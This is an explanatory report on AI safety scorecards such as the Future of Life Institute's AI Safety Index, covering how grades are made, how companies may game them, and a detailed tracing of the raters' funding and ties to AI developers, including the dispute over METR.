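# Legitimacy, Independence and Gaming Risks of AI Safety Scorecards

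## AI safety scorecards and the organizations that issue them

An AI safety scorecard is a published set of grades or scores that compares how responsibly AI developers (the companies that build AI models) manage the risks of their systems. The rater is the organization that designs and publishes the scorecard. One prominent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine developers for it in the summer of 2026, and no developer received higher than a C+.

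Raters mostly assess company conduct, such as whether a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities before release or protects employees who report problems. They rely largely on what developers have chosen to make public. In the two-page summary of its Index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that competition may reward profit over safety, and that it wants comparable grades to counter this with reputational pressure.

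Three other kinds of assessment look similar and support different conclusions. A model test measures how a particular system behaves. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a public tracker of such tests on 1 December 2026, covering 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers who hid malicious instructions in the material a model was processing got through to Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and to Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Those numbers concern one version of one model. They tell a reader nothing about who at Google or Nvidia has the power to stop a release. (The line is not perfectly clean, since FLI feeds four sets of benchmark results into one part of its Index.)

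An auditor has access to a company's internal records or systems and checks them against a stated standard. Six US companies endorsed something close to this when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the voluntary accord calls for an outside party to assess each company's safety practices and report to an independent board committee. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that they would embed evaluators with "employee-like access". Raters do not have such access. FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

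A certificate formally states that a product or organization meets a fixed standard, and the body that issues it can usually withdraw it. A scorecard has no such pass mark. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that FLI's scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs in production.

### The main raters

**The Future of Life Institute (FLI)** is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. It published its first Index, covering six companies, in November 2024, followed by editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. On 2 December 2026, the latest edition listed on its home page was Summer 2026. FLI stopped collecting evidence for that edition on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect anything developers did afterwards, including the September accord.

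**SaferAI**, a French nonprofit, grades AI developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do when those dangers appear. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on the July 2025 edition, in which SaferAI scored frameworks on 65 criteria. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% if the framework never mentioned it to 100% if the developer had put exemplary measures in place. SaferAI found that no company, including Anthropic, was close to strong risk management. It last updated its ratings in July 2026.

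Zach Stein-Perlman runs **AI Lab Watch**, a website with detailed technical assessments of how leading AI companies work to avert catastrophic risks. He last updated it on 15 September 2025, so at the end of 2026 its assessments are more than a year old.

The section on safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) scorecard uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though FLI's own graders set the marks. The section on existential safety uses Stein-Perlman's list of published safety research, which FLI extended to later papers and more companies. If FLI and SaferAI both rate a developer's framework poorly, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

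**The Foundation Model Transparency Index.** Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score how much developers disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies out of 100 for what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. The average was about 40. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

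The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Its fall since then is hard to interpret because the team rewrote the indicators and changed the list of companies for 2025. Some of the decline is clearly real, since AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Scores also depend heavily on the effort a company puts into the exercise. Developers that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to gather.

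**The White House commitments study.** In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the US government on AI safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scores how well each company kept them. Four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford carried out this one-off study, using evidence up to 31 December 2024. Two of them also work on the transparency index.

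Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, and the average was 53%. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the combinations. The team calls this substantial, but two people guessing at random would agree about half the time on yes-or-no questions where about half the answers are yes. The wording of the commitments caused much of the disagreement, since it was unclear, for example, what counts as having "advanced privacy". Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either.

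The raters also treat missing public information differently. Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no public evidence, so 11 of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The researchers acknowledge that some of those companies may protect their weights well but not disclose it for security reasons. FLI leaves this practice out of its Index because companies so rarely disclose it. The transparency index measures disclosure itself, so a zero there correctly records that a company disclosed nothing.

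### How FLI produces a grade

The Summer 2026 Index has 37 indicators, each a single item on which FLI assesses a developer. It carried 35 over from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and on military use. The indicators fall into six domains, and each domain receives one grade:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, rewards for people who report flaws
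- Current Harms (9): benchmark results, watermarking, user privacy, safety incidents, military use
- Safety Frameworks (4): how the published policy identifies, analyzes, treats and governs risk
- Existential Safety (4): strategy and research for controlling systems that could match or exceed human abilities
- Governance & Accountability (4): company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers
- Information Sharing (10): published instructions and behavior rules for models, voluntary pledges, incident reporting, lobbying on AI regulation

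The choice of indicators is itself a judgment about what safety consists of.

FLI picks companies mainly by how capable their models are, using a public leaderboard from 11 April 2026, and makes sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model in the top ten.

Next, FLI's staff collect evidence. Most of it is public: technical documents released with models, research papers, policies, benchmark results and press reports. To fill the gaps, FLI sent each company a 35-question survey on 20 April. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Answering the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, so a company that ignores it loses credit as well as a chance to supply evidence. The staff then arrange the evidence into a set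 of grading sheets for each domain, with notes on Chinese, European and US state rules so that graders can see what the law already requires of each company.

The graders received the sheets on 3 June: David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford, Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode. All seven volunteered. FLI says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

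The graders, not all of whom covered every domain, gave each company a letter grade in each of their assigned domains, using an absolute standard rather than a curve. FLI set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one grader could treat a company's whistleblowing policy as decisive while another gave more weight to its legal structure. Graders did differ in this way on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where some found little to evaluate and others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. FLI averaged the graders' marks to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps the individual marks confidential.

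Since each domain counts for a sixth of the total, the four governance indicators together weigh as much as the ten on information sharing.

### The Summer 2026 results

FLI converts letter grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale: A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, B is 3.0, B- is 2.7, C+ is 2.3, C is 2.0, C- is 1.7, D+ is 1.3, D is 1.0, D- is 0.7 and F is 0.

| Developer | Overall | Score | Winter 2025 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
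|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
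| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall letter grades are consistent with rounding down, so that each score gets the highest letter whose value it reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it gets a C+ because it falls short of 2.7. The full report's results table lists OpenAI's grade as a C, while the accompanying text says C+. FLI almost certainly intended the C, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is below 2.3 and the table shows its grade as down from a C+ in the winter.

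Averaging a company's domain letter grades gives a slightly lower number than its overall score. Anthropic's six letters convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its overall score is 2.66. The average is lower for all nine companies, as expected if FLI averages the exact domain scores and rounds them down to the printed letters.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. If all seven graders had marked every domain, one grader who was a third of a letter more generous throughout would raise a company's overall score by about 0.04 (0.3 divided by seven). That is enough to turn OpenAI's C into a C+ and bring Anthropic to the edge of a B-. Where fewer than seven people graded a domain, one person's leniency has a larger effect. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, 0.01 apart, are effectively tied. The 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is too large for one lenient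 or harsh grader to have produced.

Averaging also obscures large differences between categories. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety, so the existential safety grade is more useful to a reader who cares mainly about that risk.

### What can go wrong with a grade

A rater has legitimacy when outsiders, including the companies it scores poorly, have good reason to accept it as a judge. That depends on things like public criteria, competent graders and a way to contest mistakes.

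Financial auditing distinguishes independence in fact, which means that the people judging do so without outside influence, from independence in appearance, which means that they have no ties that would make a reasonable observer doubt it. Evaluators can have the first without the second. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers behind the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the release of an edition that scored Google. Wan and colleagues disclosed the move and said that the team had finalized the scores before it and that a colleague had independently reviewed Klyman's work. There is no sign that the job affected any score, but the team disclosed it because readers might reasonably wonder whether it had.

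Developers game a scorecard when they raise their score by satisfying its criteria without making the safety improvement that the criteria stand for. They engage in safety-washing when they present a product, company or policy as safer than the evidence supports. In the Summer 2026 edition, one of FLI's graders accused companies of safety-washing for promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

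An invented case helps to keep these apart. Say a rater gives a developer called Tarn a B for whistleblower protection.

The grade could be accurate and still lack legitimacy. Perhaps the rater wrote its criteria in private, published none of its evidence and ignored Tarn's competitors when they pointed out errors. Even if the graders were honest and Tarn does protect its staff, outsiders would have little reason to take the B seriously.

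A rater may follow an exemplary procedure even though one of its graders owns shares in Tarn, a company it grades. If she grades carefully and would have given the same mark without the shares, she is independent in fact but not in appearance. If the grader instead has no visible ties to Tarn but raised his mark after a friend there telephoned him, he appears independent but is not, and Tarn's B is too high.

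A company can game a safety scorecard even when the graders are independent and careful. Suppose a company called Tarn learns that the rater checks for a published policy and a confidential hotline. Tarn publishes a policy and sets up a hotline that nobody answers. The rater finds both and awards a B.

Finally, suppose the hotline works, the graders were fair and Tarn deserves its B. Tarn's marketing department then announces that independent experts have certified its new model as safe, although the rater never examined the model and gave the B for how Tarn treats employees who complain.

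## Finding out who pays for a scorecard

Raters need money for staff, research and publicity, and whoever provides it can usually stop. A rater therefore has a reason to keep its funders content, even if no funder ever mentions a grade. For a US nonprofit, anyone can trace most of this money through free public records:

1. Find the legal entity. The name on a scorecard may belong to a project, a website or one of several sister organizations, while tax records go by registered name and number.
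2. Read the rater's funding page. Note which donors it names, whose money it refuses and what it counts as income.
3. Check tax filings and funders' grant records. Most US nonprofits file a Form 990 every year, an information return that anyone can read. Public copies usually omit donors' names, so it helps to search from the other side too, since foundations have to report the grants they make.
4. Separate restricted from general money. A donor who restricts a gift limits it to a particular purpose or period. If the purpose is the scorecard, that donor can end the scorecard by not renewing. The rater can spend general money as it likes.
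5. Count what the rater gets for free, such as volunteers' time or access to a developer's models.
6. Divide each source by total income, including the value of the free services.

Counting free services can greatly change the answer to who funds a rater. Suppose a rater raises $160,000 from foundations and accepts no donations from developers, but Tarn, the invented developer, lets it run tests on Tarn's models for free that would cost any other customer $40,000. Tarn then provides a fifth of the rater's $200,000 in resources, even though the rater can truthfully say that it takes no developer's money.

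### Tracing FLI's money

FLI incorporated in Pennsylvania in 2014. Its tax number is 47-1052538, according to *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a database that the conservative Capital Research Center runs. The number helps distinguish FLI from sister organizations with similar names. According to FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, its executive director also sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits. These include Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, the Future of Life Foundation and the Lightcone Foundation, whose name does not resemble FLI's.

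FLI reports on its *Finances* page that it has received more than 1,800 donations from a wide range of donors since shortly after its founding. It says that Elon Musk provided seed money for an early program of AI safety research grants, and that the programmer Vitalik Buterin made a major unconditional gift in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. FLI refuses donations from all governments, from big technology companies, and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most kinds of work). It names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI (which the Index grades as xAI) as examples of companies whose money it refuses.

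FLI's audited accounts show revenue of $45,386,506 in 2025, of which $45,197,838, or 99.6%, came from the Lightcone Foundation. All other donors together gave $36,821, and the rest was interest. The 1,800 donations may well be real, but they go back more than a decade, and the count doesn't show their size.

FLI set up Lightcone, the foundation that now funds it. Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit tax data, shows that Lightcone received $162,587,667 from related organizations in 2022, its first year. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile in a grants database, records a grant of exactly that amount from FLI to establish Lightcone.

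In 2022, Lightcone's four directors were Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom also sat on FLI's five-member board. FLI paid three of them between about $92,000 and $466,000 each that year. Lightcone counted only one of its directors as independent.

The money almost certainly came from Buterin originally. This is an inference, because the public copy of Lightcone's return omits contributors' names, but FLI's finances make another explanation unlikely. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects the organization's tax returns, shows that FLI's income never exceeded $3.3 million in any year before 2021 and that its net assets were $2.4 million at the end of 2020. Contributions then jumped to $670.5 million in 2021. InfluenceWatch puts Buterin's cryptocurrency gift at $665.8 million.

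FLI lost money on the assets as it sold them and ended 2021 with $537.1 million. According to its *Statements of Financial Position*, it lost another $150.8 million on investments in 2022, gave away $372.7 million, and ended the year with $11.6 million. It received $21,898 in new donations that year.

Some of that $372.7 million is harder to trace. Besides the Lightcone grant, Kindora lists FLI grants of $25,025,000 to the Future of Life Foundation and $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that manages funds for other donors. Kindora dates all three grants to 2025, but Lightcone reported receiving its grant, the largest, in 2022, so matching amounts is safer than trusting a database's years. If FLI made all three grants in 2022, about $175 million remains, and a reader would have to look for the recipients in the grant list attached to FLI's 2022 return. The recipients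 could matter because some of the money may sit in other related organizations that could support FLI later.

Musk's contribution is small by comparison. FLI gives no figure for it, but reported about $13.5 million in total donations on its tax returns for 2014 to 2020. Musk's donations in those years cannot exceed that total, which is 2% of what FLI received in 2021 alone.

#### What FLI counts as income

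FLI's public statements about its income can mislead readers who do not check its accounts. In its *2024 Annual Report*, FLI reported a total income of about $85,000 that year and said that its endowment covered the rest of its spending. Its *Audited Financial Statements* for the same year record $21,136,620 in donations, of which $21,050,000 arrived as investments. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists a grant to FLI of exactly $21,050,000. Without that amount, the donations total $86,620, close to the income in the annual report.

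The 2023 figures fit even better. InfluenceWatch repeats FLI's claim of $624,714 in income for that year, but the audited figure for donations is $4,874,714. The difference is exactly $4,250,000, the size of another Lightcone grant.

FLI had a sensible reason to leave these transfers out: it was drawing on money it had put aside itself, and it would be odd to present that as successful fundraising. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* handled this well by describing the $85,000 as income from "individual and new donors". The annual report dropped that qualification and so understated FLI's total income by a factor of about 250. A reader who worked out funding shares from the annual report would conclude that small donors provide all of FLI's income, when they provide less than half a percent.

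The table uses the audited accounts and Kindora's grant records. It leaves out gains and losses on investments.

| Year | FLI's spending | From Lightcone | From all other donors | Interest and dividends | Lightcone's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $16.3 million | $4,250,000 | $624,714 | $176,280 | 84.1% |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | $21,050,000 | $86,620 | $135,893 | 99.0% |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | $45,197,838 | $36,821 | $151,847 | 99.6% |

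The 2023 share understates FLI's reliance on the 2021 gift because FLI also drew about $10.4 million that year from reserves that were mostly left over from that gift.

#### Restrictions, free services and spending

FLI had no donor-restricted money at the end of 2025, so its leadership could spend its funds on the Index or anything else that serves its mission. Therefore, no outside donor can end the Index by cutting off a dedicated grant.

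The most obvious free service is the graders' volunteer work, which FLI's accounts do not value separately. The five companies that answered FLI's survey also contributed some labor, although they had their own reasons. Sister organizations share costs too. The Future of Life Foundation had paid consulting fees for FLI, and FLI still owed it $430,343 at the end of 2025. This amount is a debt, so it should not be counted as a gift.

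FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other organizations. It spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, about three times as much as in 2024, and $5.0 million on staff. FLI doesn't report the cost of the Index separately, so readers can tell only that it came out of the $19.5 million that FLI did not give away. FLI is mainly a grantmaker and advocacy organization that also publishes a scorecard, and very little of its budget depends on whether people like the grades.

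#### Who has power over FLI?

Lightcone probably can't dictate to FLI, as a funder that provides 99.6% of a rater's income normally could, because the two boards were nearly identical in 2022 and Aguirre was still on both at the end of 2025. Buterin has no obvious hold over FLI either. FLI says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and because his gift was unconditional, he would have had trouble reclaiming it when he later criticized the organization. Tallinn is the only donor whose influence FLI acknowledges, which he has as one of its five directors.

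I would therefore treat FLI's direct funding as good evidence that the developers it grades cannot punish it financially, but as much weaker evidence of its independence in general. FLI's policy of refusing donations from companies doesn't rule out gifts from people who own shares in them. Lightcone held $129.5 million in publicly traded securities at the end of 2022, and its tax return doesn't itemize them.

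### SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Stanford index

Because SaferAI is French, a search of US tax returns won't find its accounts. French law requires associations to publish audited accounts in the government's official journal once they receive more than €153,000 a year in public subsidies or tax-deductible donations. Gifts from foreign donors who claim no French tax deduction may not count toward that threshold, so a missing filing would not prove that SaferAI is small or secretive.

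A Substack essay, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, names Jaan Tallinn as SaferAI's primary funder and says that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest disclosure policy. Both claims come from one writer, and a careful reader would check them with SaferAI and look at the grant lists of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes much of Tallinn's giving. The size of his share matters because a primary funder could provide 30% of the budget or 95%, and SaferAI could probably survive losing him only in the first case.

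If the essay is right, Tallinn (who has also invested in Anthropic) helps govern one rater and is the main funder of another. FLI already borrows from SaferAI's work, so a shared backer would be another reason not to count their agreement as two independent opinions.

AI Lab Watch may have no separate legal entity and no tax return, so a search for its funding has to cover Stein-Perlman's employer, any grants to him as an individual and his own statements. Readers do not pay for the newsletter. Its entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, *AI Lab Watch*, lists 20 issues, all free. That leaves his own unpaid time, an employer or a grant as possible sources of support. A one-person website costs so little to run that it may need no funder, which would make it about as independent as a rater can be, but the ratings stop when he stops working on them.

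The Foundation Model Transparency Index poses another problem, because a university's accounts are too broad to show the funding of one project. A reader can look instead at the acknowledgments in each edition's paper, the donors of the research center that hosts the project, and the grant databases of foundations that support AI policy research. Individual researchers' outside grants and paid positions are also worth checking, since a professor may bring money to the project that never passes through its budget.

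The free-services step matters more here than for the other raters. Developers that prepare their own transparency reports save the researchers from gathering the information themselves, so the project receives valuable labor from some of the companies it scores. The higher scores these companies get are not improper, but a full account of the project's support would include an estimate of their hours as well as the grants.

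### Ways to pay for ratings

**Fees from the rated companies** are the most obvious hazard. The standard example is credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for these grades through subscriptions. Since the 1970s the borrowers have mostly paid, and a borrower that expects a poor grade from one agency can go to another. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top grades to huge numbers of mortgage securities that later collapsed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, partly blamed pressure from the financial firms that paid for the ratings.

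A rater of AI developers would be in a worse position because it would have so few customers. If the nine companies in FLI's Index paid equal fees, each would supply 11% of the rater's income. There is still a serious case for fees, because the companies that create the risk would bear the cost, and a paid contract could include access to internal records that public-interest raters never see. Companies, and FLI itself, pay their financial auditors in the same way. That arrangement works tolerably well because auditors apply fixed standards and can lose their licenses, but AI safety ratings don't yet have equivalent protections. A partial remedy is for every developer to pay into a common fund while somebody else chooses the rater, so that no company can choose a lenient one.

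**Subscriptions** make a rater accountable to its readers. Investors, insurers and companies that buy AI services would want accurate warnings about developers, and most would gain nothing from flattering grades (although an investor who already owns shares in a developer might). But scorecards work through publicity, so a grade behind a paywall puts very little pressure on anyone. A rater could publish its grades for free and charge for the detailed evidence, but outsiders would then find the grades harder to check.

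**Government money** makes a rater answer to the ministers and legislators who control its budget. They may want companies from their own country to do well, which is a concern for a scorecard that compares American, Chinese and European developers. A new government may also cancel the program. But a government can require developers to hand over evidence, which no private rater can do, and public spending usually comes with audits and records that citizens can request. By refusing government money, FLI avoids the political pressure but gives up these advantages.

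**Philanthropic grants** make a rater answer to a small number of foundations. This funding suits scorecards because foundations do not usually sell AI models and will pay for work that everyone can read for free. But grants expire, and a rater that needs a renewal has to consider what its funder would like to see. Funders may also share a view about which risks matter most. The number of unrelated funders is therefore more informative than the total amount. A rater with five donors at 20% each can lose any one of them and still publish a slightly smaller edition, but a rater that gets 90% of its funding from one donor can't publish without that donor.

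A rater with an endowment doesn't need to ask for money. Once a donor has given the money without conditions, the rater only has to satisfy its own board. FLI could give every developer an F next year without losing any donations from them. But an endowed rater can also make poor judgments for years without losing income.

This security also lasts only as long as the money. Trustees who want an endowment to last forever usually spend about 4% or 5% of it each year. Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of 2022, 5% of which is $7.4 million. It gave FLI six times that in 2025, and about $70.5 million over the three years from 2023. Investment gains will have replaced some of this, and some of the money FLI gave away in 2022 may be available to it elsewhere. But FLI's own net assets at the end of 2025 would cover only about five weeks of spending at that year's rate. If Lightcone's money runs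 low, FLI will have to cut its spending sharply or find new donors, so a reader who trusts the Index because of its endowment should check the accounts each year.

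## Weighing raters' indirect ties to the companies they rate

A rater that refuses money from developers can still have an indirect financial tie to them through a third person, such as a donor or director who owns shares in one. AI safety groups have many such ties because some of the people who worried earliest about AI also invested in a company that promised to build it carefully. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part in it. According to Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026), both men also fund research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.

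### How much pull does a donor's stake have?

Suppose an investor called Ida gives money every year to a rater that grades Tarn, the invented developer, and also owns shares in Tarn.

The size of her holding matters as a share of her wealth as well as in dollars. If $10 million in Tarn is half her wealth, a fall in the share price would affect her greatly, but if she has $2 billion, she might not notice. She may also have given the shares to a foundation. She then can't get richer from them, but the foundation has more to give away when Tarn does well, so a reader would want to know who decides when it sells the shares and where its money goes.

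Ida also needs some way to affect the grade. She might have one if she sits on the rater's board, approves its budget or helps choose the graders. She might instead only give money and see the grades when everyone else does.

A reader can roughly estimate what the rater would lose if Tarn did badly by multiplying the share of the rater's income that comes from Ida, the share of her giving that depends on Tarn, and the percentage fall in Tarn's value. If these are 20%, 40% and 10%, the rater would lose 0.8% of its income, or $1,600 on a budget of $200,000. If Tarn went bankrupt, the rater would lose 8%, or $16,000. But if Ida took offense at a bad grade and stopped giving, the rater would lose the full 20%, or $40,000. The risk of offending Ida is therefore a bigger threat to the rater's independence than the risk of a fall in Tarn's share price.

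A stake in Tarn is also a reason to mark Tarn's competitors down. This matters more for a scorecard than for a test of a single model, because a scorecard ranks companies against each other. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how two American heart associations handle this problem with the experts who write their treatment guidelines. The associations count a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. A safety rater that followed this rule would bar a grader who holds Anthropic shares from grading either Anthropic or OpenAI.

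Finally, raters should disclose the tie next to the grade. Transformer, a news site about AI, does something similar in its reporting. In its article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a passage on Anthropic's links to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving includes a note that Coefficient is the site's primary funder, so readers don't have to search a finances page to find out.

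### Jaan Tallinn and FLI

Tallinn co-founded FLI and has remained on its board. In a 2023 Semafor interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, hoping to steer AI toward safety. His philosophy was "to displace money that doesn't care". He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. He offered to support OpenAI's safety research but did not invest in the company.

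It is unclear how much of Anthropic Tallinn owns. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026, so even a 0.1% stake would be worth $965 million. The company has since filed for a stock market listing, but the filing may not show his stake. US rules require a company to list the holdings of its directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5%, and Tallinn's stake could be very valuable but still below 5%.

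The Future of Life Institute says Tallinn is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as its other four directors. Two further safeguards are that the institute refuses money from Anthropic and uses outside graders.

These measures are reasonable, but a conflict policy typically asks a director to declare an interest and stay out of the vote. That would work if FLI's board were voting on a contract with Anthropic. It would do much less for the Index, because the board probably never votes on Anthropic's grade. A director who wanted to help Anthropic would have to do it earlier and less visibly, through the budget, the choice of staff or the topics FLI considers important. Tallinn's influence may also be somewhat greater than one vote in five suggests, since he sat on the board of Lightcone, FLI's main funder, in 2022.

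Direct pressure on graders could not easily have put Anthropic first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points in the Summer 2026 edition, and if all seven graders had graded it a third of a letter too high in every domain, that would explain only 0.3 points of the lead. It is harder to rule out a bias in the choice of indicators, or a bias that both favors Anthropic and hurts its rivals.

Money gives FLI little reason to protect Anthropic. FLI would probably lose almost nothing if the company failed, because its funds very likely come from Buterin's gift. The publicly traded securities that Lightcone held in 2022 cannot have included Anthropic shares, since Anthropic was a private company. (They could have included shares in Google's parent company or Meta, which FLI also grades.)

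Tallinn's public record doesn't look like that of an investor protecting his shares, either. In 2023, FLI organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, and he told Semafor he was disappointed that Anthropic and other companies he had funded did not sign it. He also called Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading companies, and that opinion may matter more than his shares. He sought out Anthropic partly because he already thought well of its founders, and selling his stake would not change his mind about them.

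FLI's disclosure is weaker. Its finances page describes Tallinn as a director and past donor but doesn't mention that he invested in Anthropic. That investment matters more to a reader judging the Index than his donations do.

The claim that Tallinn also funds SaferAI rests on one Substack essay and remains unconfirmed. If the essay is right, he could have more power over SaferAI, even without a seat on its board, than over FLI, because a main funder can decide alone not to renew, while four other directors can outvote him at FLI.

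### The dispute over METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and reviews developers' claims about their risks. It doesn't publish a scorecard, but the September 2026 argument about its independence centered on the same kind of indirect tie, and both sides gave enough detail for a reader to check it.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, and named METR as an example. Two days later, the Substack author Kevin Bass responded on X by calling for a congressional investigation and claiming that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" (Bass, 2026).

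Bass argues that METR cannot risk harming Anthropic because METR's funders would collapse if Anthropic did. Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures Foundation, which he set up with his wife, Cari Tuna. Bass says these shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio and that the foundation is the "overwhelming funder" of a network of AI safety groups, including those that fund METR. He adds that the same money supports the Tarbell Center, a journalism nonprofit, whose alarming stories about AI create demand for evaluators like METR.

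#### The $7.7 billion

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not check Bass's claims but traces the numbers to Forbes. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved an Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and estimated its value at $500 million. It later put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of the company. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a $965 billion valuation, 0.8% of which is $7.72 billion.

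The calculation is correct, but it gives the most that the shares could be worth at that valuation, because Forbes said "up to" 0.8%. The $500 million and 0.8% estimates may also both date from around March 2025, when Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion, since together they imply a valuation of $62.5 billion. If the percentage does date from then, it will have shrunk since, because Anthropic has issued new shares to other investors.

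The evidence for Bass's claim that the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio is thin. According to Protos, Good Ventures' latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic, although it groups private investments into generic categories. If the $10.1 billion excludes the Anthropic stake, a $7.7 billion stake would be 43% of the combined total, which is very large for any foundation but not a majority. This estimate also assumes that Good Ventures is the nonprofit that holds the shares.

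#### The replies

Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. This answers a charge of personal enrichment, but Bass's main complaint was that the foundation itself has an interest in Anthropic's success, and Moskovitz confirmed that a foundation holds the shares.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organization. Coefficient is legally separate from Good Ventures, though Good Ventures is its founding partner and Moskovitz is its largest funder. A commenter objected that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky also works at Anthropic now. The marriage closely links Coefficient to Anthropic, but it is not evidence of whether Coefficient pays METR.

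METR says that AI companies do not fund it and that it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. It also says that its reports disclose any conflicts it has been unable to remove. Its conflict-of-interest policy, which Protos quotes, states that METR has never received payment for assessments that identify a company and "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". The ban on employee donations is stricter than METR's position in an older fundraising post, which said it was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

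METR accepts large amounts of free access to the companies' models, for its general research as well as for evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore among METR's supporters under the usual accounting for free services, and a reader would need to know the value of that access to judge how important their support is.

#### Checking the links

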